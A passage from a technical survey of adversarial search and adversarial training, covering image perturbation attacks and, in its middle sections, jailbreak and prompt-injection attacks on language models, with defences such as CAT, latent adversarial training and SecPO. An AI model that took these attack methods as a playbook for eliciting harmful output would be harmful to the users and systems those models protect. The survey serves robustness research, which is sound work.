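Random guessing works when many settings fool the network. If a fifth of them do, ten guesses all miss 11% of the time, and if only 1% do, they all miss 90% of the time. For most images only a few settings fooled the network, but for a significant minority at least a fifth of the grid points did.

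Worst-of-10 also works for training. Each time an image came up, Engstrom and colleagues drew ten random transformations and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as standard training. Compared with training on one random transformation, this raised accuracy under the grid search from 58.9% to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 32.9% to 52.8% on ImageNet.

### Later tests with few parameters

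In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, Theau and Ducoffe (2026) found the same weakness in a system for landing aircraft. A network locates the four corners of the runway in a camera image, and a geometric solver computes the aircraft's position from them. The attacker rolls the camera and succeeds if the computed position is wrong by more than 1,000 metres.

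Auto-PGD did no better than random search when the attacker could change only the roll angle, and did worse when the attacker could also change the contrast. For rolls of up to 10° and moderate contrast changes, the median error it found levelled off at around 500 metres. GeoRobust, a global search, passed 1,000 metres within two seconds.

GeoRobust divides the parameter range into boxes and evaluates the system in each. It then subdivides every box that could contain the maximum under some assumed limit on how fast the error can change. This favours both boxes with a large error and large boxes that it has barely explored, so it keeps searching elsewhere after finding a local maximum.

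Theau and Ducoffe attribute Auto-PGD's failure to local maxima. They set the error to a constant 5,000 metres whenever the network fails to find the runway, and the resulting flat regions may also contribute.

For shifts alone, researchers still use exhaustive search. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) checks 13 × 13 = 169 shifts in steps of either a whole pixel or half a pixel. The spacing matters because one type of network in the comparison is built to give the same answer after any whole-pixel shift. For this type, the half-pixel grid contains only four distinct cases, and according to the paper, finer shifts should lower its accuracy further. Small shifts also remain a problem for large image models such as DINOv2, for which *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports an adversarial robustness below 63% under one-pixel shifts.

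### Budget lost in the ℓ1 projection

In other cases the gradient is useful, but the algorithm handles the perturbation set badly. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) study ℓ1 limits on perturbations. They mostly let the absolute changes to a CIFAR-10 image add up to at most 12, and each of the image's 3,072 coordinates must also stay between 0 and 1.

Under an ℓ∞ limit, the perturbation limit and the pixel range both apply to each coordinate separately, so clipping satisfies them exactly. An ℓ1 limit bounds the sum of the absolute changes, so budget that one coordinate cannot use is available to the others. Earlier versions of ℓ1 PGD projected onto the ℓ1 ball and then clipped to the pixel range, which left the budget freed by clipping unused.

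To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.4, the ℓ1 limit is 0.5, and a gradient step would raise them by 1.0 and 0.6.

1. Projecting onto the ℓ1 ball subtracts 0.55 from each change, leaving 0.45 and 0.05.
2. The first pixel has room for only 0.1, so clipping leaves changes of 0.1 and 0.05. The attacker has used 0.15 of the 0.5 allowed.
3. The exact projection takes both limits into account at once and gives changes of 0.1 and 0.4, which use the whole budget.

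Croce and Hein prove that the two-stage method never ends farther from the original image, in ℓ1 distance, than the exact projection, and often ends closer. The two-stage method therefore makes it hard to reach the outer parts of the perturbation set, where Croce and Hein expect the highest losses. The exact projection takes essentially the same time to compute.

The pixel range also changes the best direction. The steepest step would otherwise use the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest gradient, but the range limits how far each coordinate can move, so the attacker has to move coordinates to their limits in order of gradient size, largest first, until the budget runs out. A coordinate has room for a change of 0.5 on average, so a budget of 12 should be enough for about 24 coordinates. For uniformly random images, Croce and Hein calculate an average of 24.7.

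They isolated the effect of the projection by running each attack with both versions. The exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy in almost all cases. The gain was slight for two earlier attacks and larger for their own, ℓ1-APGD, which also adapts its step size and the number of coordinates it changes. The next table reflects all these improvements together. It compares ℓ1-APGD with SLIDE, one of the earlier attacks, at 100 steps each, and adds the result of a larger ensemble, ℓ1-AutoAttack:

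| CIFAR-10 network | SLIDE | ℓ1-APGD | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with ℓ1-APGD | 66.6% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| Trained against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
| Trained against ℓ2 changes | 32.3% | 27.1% | 24.0% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ changes | 14.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 33.3% | 41.4% | 16.9% |

The paper that introduced the second network had reported 53.0%, an overestimate of 6.5 points. On k-winners-take-all, ℓ1-APGD did worse than SLIDE. Respecting the constraint doesn't correct that network's misleading gradients, and the gradient-free Square Attack alone lowered its accuracy to 20.2%.

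The choice of search mattered even more in training. A network that earlier researchers trained with ordinary ℓ1 PGD had less than 8% robust accuracy. Croce and Hein also saw catastrophic overfitting with ℓ1 PGD, even with several steps. Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD produced the network in the first row, the most robust they tested. They suspect that ordinary PGD always changes a similar number of coordinates, so training never covers the rest of the perturbation set, but they leave the explanation open.

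### Distances without a simple projection

Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, point out that most distances beyond ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ have no formula for PGD's projection step. They adapted PyGRANSO, a general solver for constrained problems that needs no projection. It can leave the perturbation set during the search and return later, and it requires only that the distance be differentiable almost everywhere. They tested it on distances including the ℓ1.5 and ℓ8 norms.

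The solver also estimates how close the search is to a point where small allowed moves no longer help, though a poor local maximum passes this check too. AutoAttack has no such check and stops after a fixed number of steps, which Liang and colleagues found was too early for most of the images they examined.

On the usual norms, the two approaches gave similar results. For a CIFAR-10 network under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, accuracy was 80.92% under Auto-PGD, 80.87% under the general solver, and 80.77% under both together. Each figure combines attacks on the cross-entropy and the margin loss. Using both lowered accuracy only slightly further, so the two algorithms, though very different, failed to fool the network on nearly the same images.

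However, the general solver is unreliable with some losses. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, using only the cross-entropy loss, it left the model with 88.71% accuracy, compared with 69.44% for Auto-PGD. The general solver can also be about ten times slower, which makes it unattractive for training.

### Choosing which pixels to change

An ℓ0 limit lets the attacker change at most k pixels, each to any value. Choosing which pixels to change is a discrete problem, like choosing words in an attack on a language model. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 of them.

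With sparse changes, PGD can get stuck even when the projection is exact. The attack PGD₀ takes a gradient step and then keeps only the k most important pixel changes. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) describes it as very likely to get trapped in local maxima. Suppose k = 1 and the attacker has changed pixel A by 0.8, although a full change to pixel B would be better. A small step raises B by 0.1, but the projection keeps the larger change to A and undoes the change to B, so the next step starts from the same place.

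Replacing a pixel in one jump avoids this trap but makes the gradient less informative. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured how well the gradient predicts the effect of adding one fully changed pixel during a search. The correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. A search that switches whole pixels cannot shorten its steps when the linear prediction is poor, as PGD can.

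The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient only to choose which changes to try. At each step it proposes swapping some of the changed pixels for others, favouring those with a high predicted gain, and sets each new pixel to the extreme colour indicated by the signs of the gradient. It then runs the network and keeps the swap only if the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class shrinks.

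The table compares GRS with PGD₀, the better of two versions of the Sparse-PGD attack, and Sparse-RS, a random search that ignores gradients. Each attack had 10,000 steps or queries:

| Network | k | PGD₀ | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ changes | 20 | 23.7% | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against Sparse-PGD | 20 | 75.7% | 75.0% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
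| ImageNet, standard | 50 | 48.2% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer | 50 | 55.1% | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

Accepting only swaps that actually improved the attack mattered most. When GRS accepted every swap, as Sparse-PGD accepts every step, accuracy under attack on the first network rose from 4.6% to 26.1%. Across the networks in this test, the increase was 9 to 29 percentage points.

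The search can be easy even though the number of pixel sets is huge. If each pixel contributes a fixed amount to the attack, replacing a useless pixel with a useful one is always an improvement, so every local maximum is global. In this model, if 50 of the 1,024 pixels are useful and the attack needs ten of them among the 20 it changes, a search that tries random swaps and keeps only improvements succeeds after about 300 steps. On the real networks, the effect of a swap was close to the sum of the effects of its two parts, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This supports the model for single swaps but doesn't exclude stronger interactions among many pixels.

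The second network in the table was trained on the output of Sparse-PGD, and Sparse-PGD left it with more than twice as much accuracy as blind random search did. The network's gradients were misleading, with a correlation of −0.29 between predicted and true effects. But the training also produced real robustness to sparse changes. GRS left the network with 34.8% accuracy, compared with at most 11.8% for the nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes.

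## Text inputs to language models

An attacker who may change only a few pixels of an image has to choose which ones, but can still adjust their colours gradually. A language model, however, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can only replace, add or remove whole tokens, and so cannot make the small changes to the text that PGD depends on.

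### From embeddings back to tokens

The first layer of a language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of often several thousand numbers. The rest of the network is differentiable, so gradient ascent can raise the loss by adjusting these numbers. But the resulting embedding usually doesn't match that of any token, so it can't be entered as text.

A toy case with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. The input is one token, the vocabulary has three, and each embedding is a single number:

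| Token | Embedding | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 |

Suppose the loss climbs from 0.5 at token A to a peak of 2 at position 0.4, then falls to 0.1 at token B. Gradient ascent from A stops at the peak. The nearest token is A, so rounding returns the search to its starting point. Moving to B, the next token in the direction of the gradient, lowers the loss. The best token is C, but the gradient at A gives no information about it. The peak of 2 also overstates what a text attacker can achieve, since no token has a loss above 1.5.

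*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports that in large models, too, optimised embeddings often stop working when real tokens replace them, because the replacement changes the embeddings by more than the attack can tolerate.

Trying every string is infeasible. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, strings, far more than the ways to choose 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. Even checking whether a string is a local maximum takes a lot of computation. If a small move means replacing one token, each string has 20 × 49,999 neighbours, about a million, and the model must be run on all of them to be sure that none has a higher loss.

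The objective is also less clear than in image classification. Many different answers would count as harmful, and checking for them means generating text one token at a time. Attackers therefore usually maximise a surrogate objective, the probability of one chosen answer or just its opening. If the search fails, some change to the input may still produce a different harmful answer.

### Test cases with known solutions

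In 2023, text attacks seemed to show that safety training worked. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, tested two leading attacks, ARCA and GBDA, each controlling 30 tokens. When these tokens came after the user's question, ARCA made the chat model LLaMA produce a chosen toxic phrase in 61% of cases. Against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to avoid harmful output, it succeeded in 8%. GBDA succeeded in 10% of cases against LLaMA and 1% against Vicuna.

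Either Vicuna was robust or the attacks were too weak to find what was there. To tell these apart, Carlini and colleagues needed problems that certainly had a solution, and they built them by brute force on GPT-2, a small older model:

1. They took short passages from Wikipedia and looked for ones after which GPT-2 nearly always produces the same next token.
2. They placed many different token sequences in front of each passage and recorded the next token each time. They tried every sequence of a given length, or a million random ones if there were too many.
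3. They made the rarest of the recorded outputs the target. At least one sequence produces it, so a solution exists.
4. They gave the attack the passage and the target. It passed if it found any sequence that worked, not necessarily the same one.

GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama". But if the preceding text opens a bracket just before the name, a closing bracket becomes the likely continuation. The targets in the test are harmless, but that doesn't matter for judging a search.

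Carlini and colleagues built eight sets of such problems, with 2 to 20 tokens under the attacker's control. They also reran the attacks with extra tokens, up to ten times as many as the problem required. Brute force solves every problem by construction. The table gives the average share that each attack solved:

| Tokens the attack could use | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| As many as the problem required | 11.1% | 3.1% |
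| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

The better attack missed nearly nine out of ten solutions, and more than two thirds even with ten times the room.

The test fixed the target's probability at one in a million. If a random two-token sequence works that often, about 2,500 of the 2.5 billion possible sequences solve a problem, and a million random guesses would have about a 63% chance of finding one. (The 2,500 and 63% figures were calculated for this report.) Guessing on that scale is practical only for a small model, which is why the test used GPT-2.

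The pass rates do not estimate how many harmful outputs the attacks missed on Vicuna. The problems select for rare outputs and require the attacks to control a token across a stretch of fixed text, which is harder than the task they were designed for. However, Carlini and colleagues consider GPT-2 easier to attack than a model with safety training, so a search that fails on GPT-2 can't establish that Vicuna is robust.

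### The same language model with images

Some models accept images as well as text, and convert each image into vectors in the language model's embedding space. These vectors need not match any token, so an attacker can run ordinary PGD on the pixels and reach embeddings that no text produces.

Carlini and colleagues did this for four such models, starting from random images and taking at most 500 steps. The attack produced the chosen toxic output every time. The average ℓ2 change ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter, even though they set no effective limit on its size. LLaVA and Mini GPT-4, another of the models, are built around Vicuna, which had resisted more than 90% of the text attacks.

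Vicuna's fine-tuning had therefore not removed every input to its later layers that produces harmful output. Text may not be able to produce those inputs, because tokens correspond to only a finite number of points in the embedding space. The image attack also had far more freedom to vary its input than an attack using 30 tokens. For these reasons, Carlini and colleagues conjectured, rather than claimed to have shown, that better text attacks would succeed against models with safety training.

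### Text attacks after 2023

The conjecture soon proved right for many models. In May 2024, *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) cited attacks that succeed nearly 100% of the time on widely used models. Some of the newer methods use gradients to guide the choice of tokens. Others do without gradients and have a second language model revise the attack repeatedly, or train one to do so with reinforcement learning. The 2023 pass rates therefore reflect early methods. But the later success rates come from tasks without a list of known solutions, so we can't tell from them what share of the solvable cases a modern search finds.

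Weak searches made language model defences look strong, as they had with the image defences of 2018. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences with stronger searches and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the 12 had success rates near zero.

### Searching over tokens or embeddings in training

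Adversarial training of a language model needs an inner search for every training example, so the cost of searching text matters even more than it does in an evaluation. Xhonneux and colleagues compare two perturbation sets for a prompt x:

- In the token version, the attacker appends m tokens from the vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens, the set has 50,000ᵐ members.
- In the embedding version, the attacker adds a vector δᵢ to the embedding of each existing token, and each δᵢ may have length at most ε.

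Either way, the search looks for the change that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ most probable:

max over δ of log f(ŷ | x + δ)

Here f gives the model's probability of an answer, and x + δ stands for the changed prompt. The weight update then lowers

−log f(y | x + δ) + log f(ŷ | x + δ),

where y is a safe refusal. The first term rewards refusing and the second penalises the harmful answer. The search maximises only the second term, so even a perfect search would not necessarily find the worst case for the whole loss. Xhonneux and colleagues considered a separate search for the first term, but left it to future work because of the extra computation.

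A model could satisfy this loss by refusing everything. Xhonneux and colleagues prevent that in two ways. Their method CAT also trains on ordinary conversations, and their method CAPO uses a modified loss that keeps the model's answers close to those of the original model. The next table compares CAPO with R2D2, an earlier method that searches over tokens:

| | R2D2 (tokens) | CAPO (embeddings) |
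|---|---|---|
| Forward passes per search | 2,565 | 10 |
| Backward passes per search | 5 | 10 |
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 |
| Total passes in training | 165.6 million | 0.55 million |

A single token search takes 128.5 times as many passes as an embedding search, and R2D2's training takes 299 times as many as CAPO's. The training ratio is a poor measure of the search itself, because R2D2 processed 22 times as many examples as CAPO and saved work by not renewing each attack at every update. Per example processed, the published totals imply only about 13 times as many passes.

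In a token search, even 2,565 forward passes would cover only about 0.25% of the million neighbours of a single 20-token string. Ten steps over embeddings, by contrast, are about as many as adversarial training usually takes on images.

### What the embedding ball contains

The embedding ball leaves out most of the changes a text attacker can make. A relaxation of the token search would have to include all of them, so the embedding search is not a relaxation, and its maximum need not be an upper bound on the token search's maximum.

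Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a token embedding. Two embeddings of average length at right angles to each other are 141% of that length apart, so the ball of radius ε around one token's embedding will normally contain no other token's embedding. The embedding attacker also cannot append anything. The highest loss in the ball could therefore be above or below the highest loss over strings, and experiments are needed to test whether training on embedding attacks protects against text attacks.

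### Tests with real text

Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with several kinds of text search. CAT made every model considerably more robust on average. PAIR, an attack in which a language model rewrites the harmful request, succeeded on 10% of requests against Zephyr trained with CAT and 40% against Zephyr trained with R2D2. PAIR still often succeeded against Phi-3-mini and Mistral after CAT. No attack succeeded against Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO in the main tests, but those tests used only 40 harmful requests, so the true success rate could be as high as about 7%.

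The search itself produced the gain, at least in one case. Fine-tuning the model Gemma with the CAPO loss but without an attack did not improve its robustness.

A single step of length ε gave about as much robustness as ten steps but left the model slightly less useful. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, single-step training with plain FGSM led to catastrophic overfitting. The short fine-tuning may partly explain the difference, since CAPO used only 360 weight updates, while the collapse on CIFAR-10 came after more than 20 passes through the data. The loss may also be close to linear within such a small ball.

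Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the embedding attack and its loss under GCG, a gradient-guided token search. They conclude that embedding attacks can be a reliable proxy for text attacks. But the p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a sample of only four models, and all the models in this analysis were versions of Gemma. The result supports using the embedding loss to compare closely related models, but it is weak evidence for anything broader.

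They also noticed that their models, like R2D2's, had partly learned to react to sentence form. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly commands. After training, the models tended to refuse even harmless commands and to answer even harmful requests if they were written in a different style.

### Changing hidden activations

Adversarial training can also attack a model's hidden activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, run PGD on these activations at four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the positions of the prompt. They expect this to work because later layers represent the input more abstractly, so one change there may represent many different texts. But the search also moves further from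 real inputs, because a changed hidden vector may not correspond to any embedding, let alone to a string.

An untargeted search lowers the probability of the good answer, as in most adversarial training on images, while a targeted search raises the probability of a specific bad one. In one comparison, models trained with either search were about equally robust to some text attacks, but those trained with the untargeted search were much less robust to others.

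For a Llama 2 chat model, a combination of targeted hidden-layer and embedding attacks matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure of robustness and general ability. It used more than 700 times fewer passes but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Sheshadri and colleagues counted passes without considering how many can run in parallel. A token search can test many candidates in parallel, but each PGD step must wait for the previous one, so counting passes probably exaggerates the saving.

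Sheshadri and colleagues could still manually find ways to make their Llama 3 model misbehave, although they describe this as relatively difficult.

### A theory of transfer

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, offer an explanation of why training on embeddings helps against changes to the input. Their model is a linear transformer, a simplified language model that sees several worked examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. An embedding matrix W turns each input x into Wx. The attacker changes the embeddings by up to ε during training and the inputs of the last few examples during testing. Fu and Wang prove that an upper bound on the test error falls as ε grows.

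Part of the intuition is geometric. If σ is the largest singular value of W, the greatest factor by which W can stretch a vector, then an input change of length r moves the embedding by at most σr. A ball of radius ε around the embedding therefore covers every input change of length up to ε/σ. Fu and Wang's bound also depends on the singular values, and is better for matrices whose singular values are neither very large nor very small. They added a penalty on the variance of these values to CAT and reported a better balance between robustness and usefulness on six language models.

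This theory treats inputs as lists of real numbers, which can be changed by small amounts. The geometric argument fails for tokens because they are discrete, and the nearest other token usually lies outside the perturbation ball. The theory therefore explains how robustness passes through the embedding layer, but not how robustness within a small ball extends to distant tokens.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 result that training on added text of one length protects against added text up to quadratically longer. If the constants were 1, training with 20 added tokens would protect against 400, so a token search during training would need much less compute. The paper also describes MixAT, a 2025 method that mixes some token attacks into embedding training and takes about as long as CAT.

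### Prompts outside every ball

A perfect search around each training prompt would still miss requests far from all of them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models may refuse an elaborately optimised attack yet comply when someone rewords or translates the same request. They separate two sources of error: failing to find the worst change near a training prompt, which they believe current methods handle well, and using a small training set that covers too little of natural language.

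They widen the coverage with a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from an answer to prompts that might lead to it. For each kind of harmful behaviour, they generate 1,000 prompts, keep the 16 that work best against the model, and start the embedding search from these. They report considerably more robustness than with earlier methods that train on a fixed set of prompts.

Hu and colleagues also set ε to infinity, so only the number of steps limits the attack, and stopping early is part of the attack's definition. The perturbation set is then the whole embedding space, and a search that came close to the highest loss in it could move entirely away from the original prompt. How close the search comes to that maximum therefore no longer has practical meaning.

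### A return to searching text

Recent work on prompt injection has returned to tokens. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model processes for an honest user. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) aims to improve on Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains on injections written from a fixed template rather than found by search. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported that such static attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but the strongest adaptive attacks now succeed more than 95% of the time.

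Chen and colleagues search for injections against the current version of the model and train on the best of 240 attempts. This training lowered attack success by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, depending on the attack used in the test. Training on a stored collection of these injections, without new search, still lowered attack success by a factor of at least 2.5. A search can therefore help training even if it is far from exhaustive and its results are somewhat out of date.

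Changing the loss brought a further reduction by a factor of 2.4 to 4.6. Meta-SecAlign's loss penalises the model for departing from the undefended model's behaviour on attacked inputs, which is the behaviour that training should remove. The new loss instead compares the model with the undefended model's answer to the same input without the injection.

With both changes, the most successful of three adaptive attacks worked in 13.3% of cases, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. These attacks also search over text, so 13.3% is a lower bound on how often a successful injection exists.

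## Updating the weights from an imperfect maximum

Adversarial training can help even when its attacks are neither optimal nor up to date, as with the stored prompt injections used by Chen and colleagues. The usual theoretical justification, however, assumes that every weight update uses the exact worst case. A poor search can make an update useless or harmful, but some problems with the update would remain even if the search were perfect.

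### Danskin's theorem

For a single training input, let L(θ, δ) be the loss at weights θ and change δ, and let φ(θ) be the highest loss over the perturbation set S. To lower φ, training needs its slope with respect to the weights. This looks difficult because the worst δ can itself move when the weights change. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, shows when training may ignore that movement. Mądry and colleagues give it with three conditions:

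- S is non-empty and compact, which for changes to an image means closed and bounded.
- For every δ in S, the loss is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇L with respect to θ is continuous in θ and δ together.

The slope of φ in any direction v is then

φ′(θ; v) = max over δ in S* of v·∇L(θ, δ),

where S* contains every change that attains the highest loss. If there is only one such change, δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ and its gradient is ∇L(θ, δ*). The theorem does not require the loss to be concave in δ, so the inner problem may be hard as long as something solves it.

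When there is a single maximiser δ*, we can hold it fixed and vary the weights. The loss at δ* never exceeds φ, and the two are equal at the current θ. The gap between them is therefore smallest there, so its gradient is zero and the two functions have the same gradient. Training can thus find δ*, treat it as a constant and take an ordinary gradient step on the weights using the changed input.

In the one-coordinate network, let a and b be the two coefficients, currently 0.5 and 2. The left peak has height a and the right peak has height b/2, so φ, the larger of the two, is 1. The worst change is δ = 1, where the gradient is 0 for a and 0.5 for b. A small step lowers b, which lowers the worst-case loss.

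### When the search returns the wrong point

If the search stops on the flat stretch between 0 and 0.5, both hidden units are off. The gradient is then zero for both coefficients, so the update leaves the weights unchanged even though the worst-case loss is still 1.

Liang and colleagues warn of the same failure in general. They use a version of the theorem that allows for the kinks in ReLU networks, but it still requires at least one exact maximiser. In their example too, a point that is not a maximiser gives a zero direction, so gradient descent cannot proceed.

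Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that their networks violate the theorem's assumptions. They argue that training will never land on the ReLU kinks in practice because the kinks have measure zero. For local maxima, they consider a subset S′ of S in which the point PGD found is the global maximum. The theorem then applies to an attacker confined to S′, so a small step on the weights lowers the loss at this adversarial example, but it may raise the loss elsewhere in S.

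They also observed that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the loss was measured only at the points the search found. That loss can fall while the true maximum stays high, as happens when FGSM training collapses.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also says that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD, but that the training seems to work well in practice against the type of change used in training. The tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* says that better inner searches give better training in practice, although it is very hard to prove anything about the gradient at a suboptimal point.

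### Two worst changes at once

Even an exact maximiser can give a misleading gradient. Suppose θ is a single number, the attacker chooses δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is θδ. The worst-case loss is then max(θ, −θ). At θ = 0 every δ attains the maximum, so a perfect search may return δ = 1. With δ fixed at 1, the loss is θ and its gradient is 1, so a step with learning rate η moves θ from 0 to −η. The attacker's best choice is now δ = −1, and the worst-case loss rises from 0 to η, however small η is.

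In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher uses this example against a corollary in Mądry and colleagues' paper. According to the corollary, the negative gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues had already published this objection, with their own counterexample, in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

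If v is the gradient at the maximiser that the search returned, the theorem gives φ′(θ; v) ≥ v·v, so moving along v raises the worst-case loss. The error in the proof is to infer from this that moving along −v lowers the loss. That inference is valid where φ is differentiable, but a tie between maximisers can put a kink in φ, where the loss can rise along both v and −v.

In this example θ = 0 is already the best possible weight, so no step could have helped. With two weights, the update can fail even though a good step exists. Suppose that two changes are tied for the worst, with losses 2a + b and −a + b, and that both weights are currently zero. (The numbers are invented for illustration.)

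| Step | Change in first loss | Change in second loss | Change in worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the gradient of the first loss, (2, 1) | −5η | +η | +η |
| Against the gradient of the second loss, (−1, 1) | +η | −2η | +η |
| Against (0, 1), which lowers only b | −η | −η | −η |

Latorre and colleagues' method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), looks for a step like the one in the last row. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as finding the best combination of the weight gradients from a finite set of adversarial examples, using non-negative shares that add up to one. In the table, shares of one third and two thirds give (0, 1), the shortest vector that any such combination can produce. Stepping against this vector lowers the worst case fastest. When the shortest vector is zero, as for θδ at θ = 0, no direction lowers the worst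 case to first order.

On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues trained networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using the statistics of the current batch. Robustness rose faster with DDi than with PGD early in training, and training was more stable. PGD still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a limitation that they say current theory cannot explain.

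It is also unclear how often exact ties occur. Cevher's evidence that maximisers are typically not unique is that searches from different starts end at clearly separate points with similar losses, but similar losses need not be equal. If one change gives even a slightly higher loss than every other, the theorem applies and a sufficiently short step lowers the worst-case loss.

An update at a near-tie can still increase the worst-case loss if the step is too long. In the example with loss θδ, let θ be 0.01 and the learning rate 0.1. The maximiser is unique, but the step moves θ to −0.09 and the worst-case loss rises from 0.01 to 0.09.

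Training also tends to create ties, because it lowers the highest peak until another is equally high. In the one-coordinate network, lowering b from 2 to 1 brings both peaks to 0.5. The argument that training never lands on a kink is therefore more convincing for ReLU kinks than for ties between maximisers.

However, one bad step need not ruin the training. In the two-weight example, suppose the first step goes against the gradient of the first loss, which raises the worst case to η. The second change now gives the highest loss, and two steps against its gradient bring both losses down to −3η. Three steps against (0, 1) would have led to the same weights.

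A general result explains this recovery when the loss is convex in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states a convex version of Danskin's theorem, in which the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient of φ. A subgradient is the slope of a plane that touches φ at the current weights and never lies above it. Steps against subgradients may raise φ for a while, but they approach the minimum if the step sizes shrink suitably. Neural-network losses are not convex in the weights, so this answers the objection only in part.

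### Jumps in the worst-case change

Liu and colleagues' bound allows the gradient of the worst-case loss to jump between nearby settings of the weights. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that the bound does not account for how the worst-case change to the input depends on the weights. If that change varies smoothly with the weights, so does the gradient.

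For a linear classifier with two classes, the way the worst change depends on the weights can be worked out exactly. Under an ℓ2 limit of size ε, the worst change points along or against the weight vector and turns gradually with it. If the weight vector's ℓ2 norm stays at least m, moving the weights by a distance r moves the worst change by at most εr/m. Under an ℓ∞ limit of size ε, the signs of the weights determine which corner of the perturbation set is the worst change. When a weight crosses zero, the corresponding coordinate of the worst change jumps by 2ε.

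When that weight is exactly zero, every value of the coordinate gives the same loss. The jump is therefore another instance of tied maximisers. The search does not cause it, because a formula gives the exact solution.

Kanai and colleagues extend the analysis to general models and find that the worst-case loss is locally smooth when the perturbation that maximises the loss lies inside the perturbation set or on the boundary of an ℓ2 ball. But their bounds can get worse as the loss becomes flatter with respect to the input. In one dimension, for example, the loss cδ − (μ/2)δ² has its maximum at δ = c/μ, so the smaller the curvature μ, the further the maximum moves when a weight update changes c. Flattening the loss, which makes the inner search easier, could therefore make the outer minimisation harder.

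Kanai and colleagues used EntropySGD, an optimiser that averages over nearby weights, to smooth the outer problem. They report that it made adversarial training faster and improved robust accuracy.

### Measuring how far the search has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, propose a score for each search result, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at the point x + δ, the score under an ℓ∞ limit is

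c = max over δ′ in S of (δ′ − δ)·g = ε‖g‖₁ − δ·g.

This is the largest further gain that the linear approximation at the current point predicts anywhere in the perturbation set. It is zero at an interior point where the gradient is zero, and at the corner that lies in the direction given by the signs of the gradient.

In the one-coordinate example, the slope at δ = 0.75 is 2, so the score is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which equals the height still to climb. The score is 0 both at the lower peak on the left and on the flat stretch. A low score therefore means that the search has converged, but not that it is near the global maximum. A network whose gradients have almost vanished would also get low scores.

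On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the score predicted the strength of the attack. Wang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD on the test images at ε = 8/255 and sorted the results into 20 groups by score. Accuracy rose and average loss fell roughly linearly as the score increased.

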